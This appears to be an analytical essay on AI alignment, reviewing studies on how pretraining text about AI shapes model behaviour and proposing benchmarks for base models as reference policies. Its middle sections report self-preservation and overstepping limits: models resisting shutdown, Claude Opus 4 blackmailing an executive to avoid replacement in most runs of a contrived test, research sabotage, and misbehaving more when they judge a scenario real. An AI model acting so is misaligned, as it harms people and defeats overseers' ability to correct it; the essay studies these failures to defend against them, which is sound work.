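Base models did best in long exchanges in which each side remembered what the other had done. Crises between governments are like this too, with offers, threats and retaliation, so some of the advantage may carry over. The size of the sum didn't seem to matter in bargaining. Base models won by 73 to 1 when players divided $100 and by 62 to 2 when they divided $1 million, though the $1 million was presumably hypothetical.

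A player in these games loses very little by refusing an offer, and no move is catastrophic. An officer who has minutes to decide whether a missile is coming may act quite differently from a volunteer at a computer. The experiments can't show whether a base model would predict that difference correctly.

The games also avoid the problem of dramatised text, because few thrillers are about dividing money with a stranger and a transcript of numbered offers doesn't resemble a thriller. A base model could therefore do very well in bargaining games and still give a nuclear strike a probability of 7%.

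An ambiguous radar warning is also more like a first round than a later one, because the officer may have no history with the other side and must make one irreversible decision. Post-trained models predicted people's choices at least as well as base models did in first rounds, and better on lotteries, which are also single choices under uncertainty.

An inaccurate model of people can also be the safer one, as in the ship evacuation example. Shapira and colleagues recommend base models for simulating people over many rounds. Post-trained models are worse at this because they lean towards approved behaviour, but that tendency might make them better reference policies in a crisis, provided it persists in situations that post-training never covered.

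## Experiments that change what a model reads about AI

Testing whether stories caused behaviour like GPT-4-Base's nuclear attacks would require several models that differ only in their training data. Researchers have trained such models to study the effects of text about AI systems, but apparently not the effects of text about people in a crisis.

### An answer about shutdown

Some earlier evidence came from influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a model's output would change if its training text included an extra copy of a passage. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They examined an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down because it would rather keep existing and learning. In the largest model, the passage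 that most influenced this answer came from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave its lonely computer, Hal, behind.

The second most influential passage was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert while a snake watches him. Another highly ranked passage described a person struggling through a day of chronic illness. So text about people who want to survive seems to have influenced the answer, along with text about machines that want to survive. In a model with 810 million parameters, by contrast, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning.

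This is suggestive evidence at best. The method approximates the effect of very small changes to a finished model, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger shifts during training. They searched only a fraction of the training text and found that influence is usually spread over many passages, so removing the novel about Hal might have changed the answer very little.

### The hypothesis

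Alexander Turner (TurnTrout), a researcher at Google DeepMind, popularised the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers don't want. According to the hypothesis, a model trained on predictions that AIs will deceive people may deceive people itself, because it has learned that AIs behave this way. This hypothesis assumes much less than the character destiny argument, which assumes that an imitator comes to believe it is inside a story about a superintelligence.

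Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives a harmless example of the mechanism, in which a model behaves like a chatbot it has read about. Researchers fine-tuned a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they then told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Raemon, commenting on Turner's post, objected that a highly capable system would rediscover deception by itself, whatever developers removed from its training text. Turner replied that a model can know that deception exists without having learned to expect it of itself, so the aim was not to keep the model ignorant. Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, pointed out that the post quoted the passage about Hal but left out the one about the man in the desert. The omitted passage suggests that a model can learn about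 self-preservation without any stories about AI.

Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical". In most existing experiments, researchers fine-tuned a finished model on a concentrated set of documents, and Turner wanted to know whether the effect would remain strong if they scattered such text through the pretraining data instead.

### Four models

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models that were meant to differ only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the other 50 billion came from longer and better documents, used in a stage called midtraining.

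- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- The filtered model learned from the same collection with most of the text about AI removed.
- A third model learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AIs behave well when the stakes are high.
- A fourth learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly.

The filter used a list of words and phrases to remove any document that named a fictional AI villain such as HAL 9000 or Skynet, an AI company, an AI safety organisation, or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that combined a word such as "robot" with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents. Tice and colleagues replaced them with extra copies of documents that had passed the filter.

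The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens. They were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Each described an AI in a particular situation, what it chose, and why it rejected the alternative.

To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question tells the model that it is an AI, describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The 2,671 questions based on articles, essays and podcasts had on average about 2,800 matching documents of each kind, good and bad. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

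The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the unfiltered model chose the better action only slightly more often than chance. The good examples had a large effect even on the held-out questions. The bad examples had a small effect on the matched questions and none on the others.

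That last result depends on when the model saw the documents. When Tice and colleagues added bad examples only during midtraining, the rate of misaligned choices rose to 67% on the matched questions and 60% on the held-out ones. Adding them in a short extra stage at the end gave rates of 73.5% and 68%. These versions used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the version with bad examples throughout. Good examples in the same final stage brought the rate below 1% on both sets. So bad examples can change a model's answers to new questions, and recent text has more effect than text from early in training.

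If we treat these averages as the probability of a single act, we can compare them with the reward gaps calculated earlier for a KL penalty. Adding good examples throughout training cuts the odds of the misaligned choice by a factor of eight, which has the same effect as a reward gap of about 2.1β. Filtering has the same effect as a gap of about 0.6β. Reducing the dramatised reference's 7% to one in a million took a gap of 11.2β, so changes of this size would help a good deal but would not be enough.

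### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models the same way, on about 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. They repeated the test with several system prompts (standing instructions to the model). The results below are for the questions with matching documents.

| Training text | No system prompt | Told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
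|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples throughout | 13% | 9% |
| Bad examples throughout | 27% | 21% |
| Bad examples at the end only | 46% | 43% |

The benefit of the good examples clearly survived. But the model with bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered one. The same happened on the held-out questions, where it scored 15% and the unfiltered model scored 31% with the same prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned a clear picture of it. Other researchers have found something similar with toxic text. But the models that received bad examples late stayed worse than the unfiltered one, so this explanation would have to apply only to early exposure. If text can make a base model worse and the final assistant better, developers can't judge training data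 by testing the base model alone.

A model can also get a low misalignment score without the good documents. Olmo 2, an open model of similar size trained without them, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same system prompt. It had more extensive training in other respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. The good documents also didn't protect models from later damage, since all four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice.

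### How much the experiment establishes

The experiment with added documents is good evidence that text about AI can change how a model answers questions about AI. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the text models ordinarily learn from, because Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents to match each question in the first set. The held-out questions help address this weakness, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about many of the same dangers.

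The filter tests the effect of ordinary text, but it removed much more than stories about AI villains. Its most common triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks". One removed document reported on a public meeting about the military's use of AI, and another was a podcast transcript that included an advertisement for a networking course. The fall from 45% to 31% could have come from removing novels, news, safety research or technical writing, or from the repeated documents that replaced them. Tice and colleagues also did only one training run per condition, so their error margins of one or two points cover changes in prompt wording but not differences between runs.

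The filtered model had read little about AIs, so it may have answered the questions as if the AI were any other worker with instructions to follow. If so, it predicted better behavior from ordinary workers than the unfiltered model predicted from AIs. But the questions were mostly about developers, oversight and shutdown, so the score may be weak evidence of how the model predicts a military general would behave.

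The models also only answered multiple-choice questions. Tice and colleagues explain that models this small can't do the long tasks a more realistic test would need. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The right answers are therefore obvious to a capable model, and choosing them is weak evidence about what it would do with real authority.

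Tice and colleagues did test some fiction separately. They added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, among them a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, and in another run nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both worked much less well than the documents written to match the questions. This might mean that fiction has less influence per token, since so much of a story is scenery and plot. But the stories were also mostly set in low-stakes situations unlike those in the test, so the comparison doesn't separate genre from relevance. (Anthropic has since reported better results from training Claude on stories about AIs.)

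### Larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

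On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all three chose well much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had. The effect was weaker on tests less similar to those questions. In realistic conversations, the models given good or bad documents usually did at least as well as the model given neither. On agentic tasks, such as impossible coding problems that test whether a model will cheat, the three were indistinguishable on average. On one test of concern for human welfare, the model given bad documents did better than the one given good documents. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may work by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AI in them behaves.

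This is a serious problem for the strong version of the hypothesis, but it doesn't quite refute it. OpenAI's researchers added the documents late and in one round, and they left open whether the effect would last longer with more text or earlier text. Their result fits the view of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, that pretraining influences a model's alignment much less than post-training does.

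Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point at which later training overrides earlier training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crews. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer. When the two methods later gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a test of only its stated views would have missed the change.

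Another of their tests is closer to the case of a model in a crisis, where pretraining has covered the subject and post-training has not. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's rules but left out two. The same large model followed the two missing rules 19% of the time without the documents and 53% of the time with them. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. So what a model learned from documents can affect its behaviour in situations post-training didn't cover, but unreliably.

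The documents in that experiment described an invented world, so the model had no earlier beliefs about it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to change an association that a model already had. They added documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring system) as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to reward hack would not become misaligned in other ways. The models described reward hacking favourably but became broadly misaligned anyway. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can predictably add new associations but do not easily override old ones. If a model has learned from thousands of thrillers that an alarm leads to an attack, adding calm documents late in training may change what it says about officers more than what it has them do.

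### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied dramatised text about people in crises, but *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some reason to think that such text would affect an AI character too. It fine-tuned models on stories about human characters. In one experiment, training on 6,000 stories gave the assistant misaligned behaviours that appeared in response to a trigger. In another, the assistant took on the characters' preferences. But the sets of stories were small and came at the end of training, and the characters weren't deciding whether to start a war.

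A proper test could follow Tice and colleagues' design. Researchers would find the pages in a pretraining collection where somebody has to decide whether to use force, evacuate a town or give up power, and label each as fiction, news or another kind of text. They would then train one model on the whole collection, one without those fiction pages, one without those news pages and one without either, replacing the removed pages with text of the same kind on other subjects. Training a model on fiction alone would be less useful. As Roland and So explain about their own comparison, such a model would have to learn the whole structure of English from novels, and most of what it learned would have nothing to do with fiction.

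Two further models would be trained on added documents about the same real crises, one on sober accounts and the other on accounts written as thrillers. The events and outcomes would have to match so that only the style differed. Tone would need its own control, because gloomy text might change a model's behaviour regardless of how it portrays people. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) found that negative stories in the prompt made several models less accurate on moral questions.

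*Social Priors* (2026) shows how to build such a control. Its main documents describe people treating one another badly, and a comparison set describes misfortunes that nobody caused. An effect that appears only with the main documents must come from their portrayal of people. A third set describes good luck. Its first version was almost neutral in tone because most of the documents dwelt on the danger before the happy ending. Writers of sober crisis documents could easily make the same mistake.

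The test would give each model the same decision, with either an officer or an AI making it, in either a duty log or a thriller, and record the probability of each action. If removing fiction from the training data made violence less likely in the duty log, dramatised text would be distorting the model's predictions about real officers. If it changed the probabilities only in the thriller, a developer could avoid much of the problem by avoiding dramatic prompts. If it changed them in neither, behaviour like GPT-4-Base's would more likely come from news, history or confusion about the task.

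Removing text would be more informative than adding it. In the earlier example with invented numbers, about three pages in 10,000 concerned a decision to use force. If added documents made up 1% of the collection, they would outnumber those pages by more than thirty to one, and an effect at that proportion would be little evidence of how ordinary training text affects a model.

The cost isn't prohibitive. Tice and colleagues put the price of training one of their models at about $35,000, so the six models described here would cost about $210,000, not counting the work of finding and labelling the pages. Choosing the model size is harder. A model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too weak to interpret an ambiguous radar warning, and a null result from it wouldn't rule out an effect in larger models.

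## When a trained model falls back on its pretraining

In May 2026, Anthropic attributed a well-known failure of its Claude 4 models to their pretraining. Unlike the small experimental models described so far, these were commercial products with full post-training. Anthropic's researchers concluded that post-training hadn't covered the kind of situation in which the models failed, so the models acted as their pretraining text suggested an AI would. If this is right, the pretraining prior can determine what a finished assistant does, whether or not its developers used a KL penalty.

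### The blackmail test

Anthropic described the failure in a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", its term for a model deliberately choosing a harmful action while working as an agent. In the main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI that reads email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and can send messages without anyone's approval. Its assigned goal is to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it that afternoon and install a system with a more global outlook. Other emails show that Johnson is having an affair.

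Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail Johnson in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, and most tried blackmail at least some of the time. In a second version of the test, the replacement system had the same goals as the model, so the only threat to the model was being replaced.

| Model | Replacement by a system with different goals | Replacement by a system with the same goals |
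|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% |

No model attempted blackmail when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. Giving Claude Opus 4 a rule against using personal affairs as leverage, and two similar rules, cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

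Anthropic stressed that the scenarios were artificial. Its researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive couldn't be reached, and that any likely successor would agree with Johnson. When models had an ethical way to pursue their goals, they generally preferred it. At the time, Anthropic knew of no cases of such misbehavior in real use. The 96% is therefore the rate in a situation built to produce blackmail, not an estimate of how often a deployed model would attempt it.

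### Three explanations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless could have encouraged it by accident. Training for other abilities, such as coding, could have generalised badly. Or the safety training could have failed to cover some situations, and the model fell back on its pretraining prior in them. They concluded that this gap in the safety training was largely responsible.

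Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat with no tool use. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chatting. But in the blackmail test, the model had an inbox and could send email. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it predicted an AI in such a story would do.

This resembles the problem of guessing the genre, except that one of the possible sources of behaviour is now the character that post-training taught. As a simplification,

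P(blackmail) = s × P(blackmail | trained character) + (1 − s) × P(blackmail | character from pretraining),

where s is the probability that the model acts as the trained character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained character never blackmails anyone and the other does so 80% of the time. If s is 75%, the model attempts blackmail in 20% of runs. Developers can raise s by training on more kinds of situation, or they can improve the character that the model falls back on.

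The evidence for a gap in coverage is fairly good. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chat exercises they used for safety training. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were no use for answering them. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these exercises then improved the model's results slightly but significantly faster on honeypot evaluations, which give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and count how often the model takes it. This would make sense if the model had learned to behave well mainly in prompts that looked like plain chat, although the new system prompts may have helped as much as the tools.

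A test that varied the AI's name suggests that the model could also drift away from the trained character. In another honeypot evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when the AI was called Claude. The rate was still quite high with the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the failure. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

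There is less evidence that the model took the prompt for a story. Nobody measured which genre it inferred, and the name test is compatible with other kinds of fallback. In a related experiment from Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 first had to decide whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of those it had called real and 6.5% of those it had called an evaluation. This result is compatible with the story explanation, although a model that was merely playing a part might be expected to misbehave more when it thought nothing was real. Characters in thrillers also believe that their situation is real, so a model continuing a thriller could well write that it is. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

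To test the other two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning. Alignment improved during the run, even in the baseline version, which had no special preparation. If this kind of training had taught Claude 4 to blackmail people, more of it should have made alignment worse. However, the run used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it is evidence against the first explanation but provides little evidence about the second, in which training for coding and other abilities was to blame.

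### What reduced the misbehaviour

The obvious remedy was to train the model on situations like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these and on several alternatives. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot evaluations covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

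| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good behaviour and good reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with good reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of the right action helped surprisingly little by itself. To get examples with better reasons, the researchers gave the model instructions while it wrote them, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instructions before training. In the resulting examples, the model discussed why the unethical option was wrong, whereas before it had often just ignored that option.

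In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks to them. In one, a security architect at a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be allowed to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number and suggests letting the software take minor, reversible steps immediately but requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt the supply. The quality of these answers mattered. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should think and behave), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

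The model trained on the advice also scored best overall on a broader automated audit for misaligned behaviour. Training on near-copies lowered the score on the honeypot evaluations but didn't reduce misbehaviour on the parts of the audit that were unlike the training. A developer who used only near-copies could therefore lose the honeypot evaluations as a warning sign while most of the underlying problem remained.

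Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the pretraining prior with synthetic document training, which is further training on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining documents. Some of the texts discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behaved well. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other situations in the tests. The researchers trained a base model on these texts, then on a small set of ordinary chat examples. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

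That cuts the odds of blackmail by a factor of about eight, the same reduction Tice and colleagues got in their small base models by adding good examples throughout pretraining. The blackmail rate was still falling when the collection of documents reached 350 million tokens, so a larger collection might lower it further.

One set of about 12,000 stories portrayed an AI with what the researchers call good mental health. The AI set boundaries, kept its self-criticism under control and stayed calm, and the narration described its reasoning. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding the set to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

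The benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models that had received them ended up better than the baseline. But this was the run on harmlessness exercises, which pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. Training that pushes the other way may do more damage. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, 164 contrary examples overrode most of what a model had learned from documents about how to act. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating.

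### Did stories about evil AIs cause the blackmail?

Anthropic publicly made a stronger claim than Kutasov and colleagues' results support. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) quotes the company as believing that the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The article describes this explanation as plausible but probably incomplete.

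The main evidence is that stories about good AIs reduced the blackmail. But a remedy can work without reversing the cause. A person who learned to cheat at cards from a friend might stop after reading a novel about an honest gambler, and this wouldn't mean novels had taught them to cheat.

Research on Google's Gemini found a real example of this gap using the same blackmail test. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2026) studied the stage of post-training in which a model learns from worked examples written by another model, called the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, substituting a different teacher's answers eliminated the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. So the new answers could suppress the behaviour even though the model didn't need the old ones to acquire it.

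Engels and Nanda traced the blackmail largely to behaviour that Gemini had picked up from its teacher, which supports the view that a company's own training can be at fault. Pretraining could still be the original source, because the teacher must have acquired the behaviour somehow. But the finding makes the 65% baseline blackmail rate in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment harder to attribute to pretraining. The baseline model looks like a base model with a little chat training, but its chat examples came from the training run of a production model. An already trained Claude presumably wrote the answers and could have passed on a tendency to blackmail.

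*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a forum post that criticises the company's claim, offers two other explanations. ("Hyperstition" here means that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it.) The first is that the test reads like fiction. It is full of details that a writer would include only because the plot will need them later, such as an affair, which a story about an email system has little reason to mention unless somebody is going to use it. The model may have drawn on stories about people blackmailing each other and played a resentful employee. The second is that reinforcement learning gave the model a weak drive for power and the model recognised blackmail as a way to get it. In both cases, enough positive stories might have overwhelmed the tendency.

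A commenter replied that the experiment is still useful evidence because it shows that the pretraining prior affects behaviour even after standard post-training. The commenter also expected that role-playing and the contrived plot were important. The reply seems right about pretraining in general, but it doesn't establish that stories about AIs were responsible. Testing that would require removing those stories from the pretraining text. Tice and colleagues came closest to such a test, but their model was small and their filter also removed a lot of factual writing about AI.

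The system prompt supplied part of the plot by telling the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A critic who writes as nostalgebraist thought this wording was well suited to producing self-preservation, and described some tests in a thread on *evhub's Shortform*, a page of short posts by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. In one heavily rewritten version of the scenario, nostalgebraist removed the instruction and found no reasoning about self-preservation in ten runs of Claude Opus 4. But the model still attempted blackmail when the instruction was removed from the original scenario, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

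Defenders of such tests answer that real use can be strange too. According to *ais will be used in unhinged configurations*, unusual prompts and faulty software put deployed models in many situations that look unrealistic. A crisis can look like fiction even when the software works. An officer with an ambiguous radar warning may have a few minutes to decide and no way to reach headquarters, after a week of threats from a rival government. If a dense plot is enough to make a model act like a character in a thriller, a real emergency could have the same effect. The test's resemblance to fiction is therefore a good reason to doubt that the 96% figure predicts behavior in ordinary office work, but it gives little reason to expect better behavior in a crisis.

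A KL penalty towards the base model would help preserve the blackmail if it came from pretraining, but would help reduce it if it came from reinforcement learning, since the base model would then be safer than the trained model. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the misbehaviour of current models to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, especially on tasks whose results are hard to check. It concerns more everyday failures than blackmail, so both explanations could be correct about different failures.

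The gap in safety training is the best-supported step in Anthropic's account. The model plausibly filled that gap with expectations from pretraining, but the experiments haven't ruled out other parts of post-training as the source. The claim about stories of evil AIs is still a guess, though a reasonable one. Text about people may have contributed too, as it seems to have in the answer about shutdown that Grosse and colleagues examined.

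### Since the fix

Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and every Claude model since have scored zero on the original test, according to The Next Web. The first zero is less impressive than the later ones because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only commercial models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies.

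A measured rate of zero is also imprecise. Anthropic ran its blackmail test 100 times per model in 2025, and a model that never attempts blackmail in 100 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. More runs would narrow this range for that scenario but wouldn't show how the model behaves in others. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own.

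In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe newer models from several developers misbehaving in other simulations, for example by secretly changing code or helping a user to hide fraud. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems. Lindsey's team now prioritises finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour by examining what happens inside the models. This work could eventually test the story explanation more directly.

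### Where post-training is thin

Claude 4 had learned a lot about avoiding harm, but almost entirely in chat. Connecting the model to an email account was enough to make much of that training ineffective. A system managing a real crisis would probably be in a situation that differed from its training examples in more ways. It might have an unfamiliar name, control unfamiliar equipment, and face a kind of decision absent from those examples.

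A reference policy's flaws therefore matter most in such situations. Training under a KL penalty leaves those flaws in place wherever they don't affect the reward. Evidence from Claude 4 suggests that something similar can happen when the training examples don't cover a situation, even without a KL penalty and even if the model has learned the relevant principle elsewhere.

Using an instruction-tuned model as the reference doesn't avoid this. Such a model could refuse every harmful request in chat and still be a dangerous reference for an agent that can launch missiles. Its developers would have to test it with the same tools, names and instructions the agent will have.

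Kutasov and colleagues recognise that developers can't write training examples for every harmful situation, and the same is true of crises. Their results offer two partial substitutes. Training a model on advice about other people's dilemmas improved its own conduct when it had tools, and training it on documents about good AIs improved its conduct in situations the documents didn't mention. Either method might make a model more restrained in a war or a disaster, but they didn't test this.

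The dilemmas in their tests were also morally simple. Blackmail, sabotage and framing an innocent person are plainly wrong, and the model only had to refrain from them. An officer who receives a radar warning may have to choose between two acts that could each be disastrous, and the right choice depends on how often such warnings are false. A model can learn never to blackmail anyone without learning anything about how to make that choice.

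## How to measure whether a base model is fit to be the reference

A developer who wants to use a base model as the reference policy needs to know the probability the model assigns to a catastrophic act and how often people commit that act in the same situation. No published benchmark measures both. The test below combines published methods with some that nobody seems to have tried. The new parts are labeled in each step.

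Hu and colleagues' SimBench comes closest, but it consists of self-contained survey questions, puzzles and dilemmas. Models also did worse on its datasets about choices, such as risky gambles, than on opinion surveys. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six chat models with students at American universities who had played the same simulated crises, including a wildfire and a confrontation over Taiwan. Each group of students made one choice per question, so the results don't show how often people in general would make that choice. The study included no base models.

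The worked example is the officer with an ambiguous radar warning, and all the numbers in it are invented.

### Step 1: choose the events and fix the actions

Researchers first choose a class of events, such as evacuations or street conflicts, for which there are records of what people did. They then list the possible actions and rank them by severity before anyone looks at the model's answers. Wargame studies already fix their actions in advance. For example, Solopova and colleagues' simulations offered three to six options for each type of decision, with severity on a six-level scale. This method differs by using records of real crises instead of games or surveys.

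Suppose an air force releases its complete log of 20,000 ambiguous warnings. Officers checked the reading again in 60% of cases, reported to headquarters in 35%, raised the alert level in 4.98% and fired in four cases, or 0.02%. Because they fired only four times, the 95% confidence interval for the firing rate runs from about 0.005% to 0.05%.

Defining the actions early stops researchers from choosing definitions that suit the results. Suppose 60 of the officers who raised the alert level also fired a warning shot. Counting warning shots as firing would raise the human rate to 0.32%, and a model that fires ten times too often when warning shots are excluded could look safe when they are included.

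### Step 2: write each situation in several framings

Researchers then write the same situation as an incident log, a court record, a news report, a page of a novel and a message to an AI agent. The facts, including the time available, have to stay the same in every version. Payne found that Claude Sonnet 4 was patient in open-ended games but took nuclear gambles when it faced a deadline, so adding a deadline to the novel would change the situation as well as the genre.

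This comparison of genres is a proposal. In a related experiment, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) had models play out the dispute over Greenland. In the English-language games, escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6% of all actions when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. But that prompt changed what the models had reason to expect, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

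Some framings also contain information about the outcome. The air force logs every warning, but a court record usually exists because something went wrong, and a news report because something newsworthy happened. A model that predicts more shooting in a court record may therefore be accurate. Only its predictions for the incident log should match the human rate.

The message to the AI agent is the most important framing for training, so it should use the deployed agent's name, tools and standing instructions.

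### Step 3: read the probabilities

To measure how a model chooses from a list of actions, researchers can end the prompt with a half-finished data field, as Shapira and colleagues did, so that the next token should be the label of an action. They then divide the model's probability for each label by the total for all the labels. This takes one pass through the network and no sampling.

A data field would look odd in a novel, so for that framing they sample continuations and classify what the officer does. They should use both methods on the incident log to see whether the results agree. The results may differ, since in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame the models' aggressiveness depended on whether they simulated a discussion between players or stated the team's actions directly.

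Several checks are necessary.

**Order and wording.** Tice and colleagues tested each question with four wordings and both orders of the two answers, for eight prompts. With four actions, four rotations of the list put each action in each position once, so four wordings make 16 prompts per framing. Researchers should report the highest probability as well as the average, because harmless changes of wording can have a large effect. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that such changes could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

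Descriptions of the decision-maker need the same care. In a game of risk and reward, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B was more cautious than people when it had no persona and less cautious than people when it was given one. But half of the personas were risk-takers, so the average with personas partly reflects that mix.

Shapira and colleagues require a model to put at least 80% of its probability on the allowed answers. This is too lenient for rare acts, because it leaves up to 20% for other answers, which is 1,000 times the rate at which officers fire. Researchers should also sample and classify what the model writes when it doesn't give an allowed answer.

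Failed calls to a model need their own category. Adl and Williams' software recorded a peaceful offer whenever a call failed, which happened about 3% of the time in the genuine English-language games. They marked these cases so they could exclude them, because counting the default offers would make a model look more peaceful than it is.

A player choosing uniformly at random among four actions fires 25% of the time. A model that does this on 1% of occasions fires at least 0.25% of the time, more than 12 times the human rate. One untried check is to add an option nobody would choose, such as repainting the control room. If a model is as likely to repaint the room as to fire, it is probably misreading the task.

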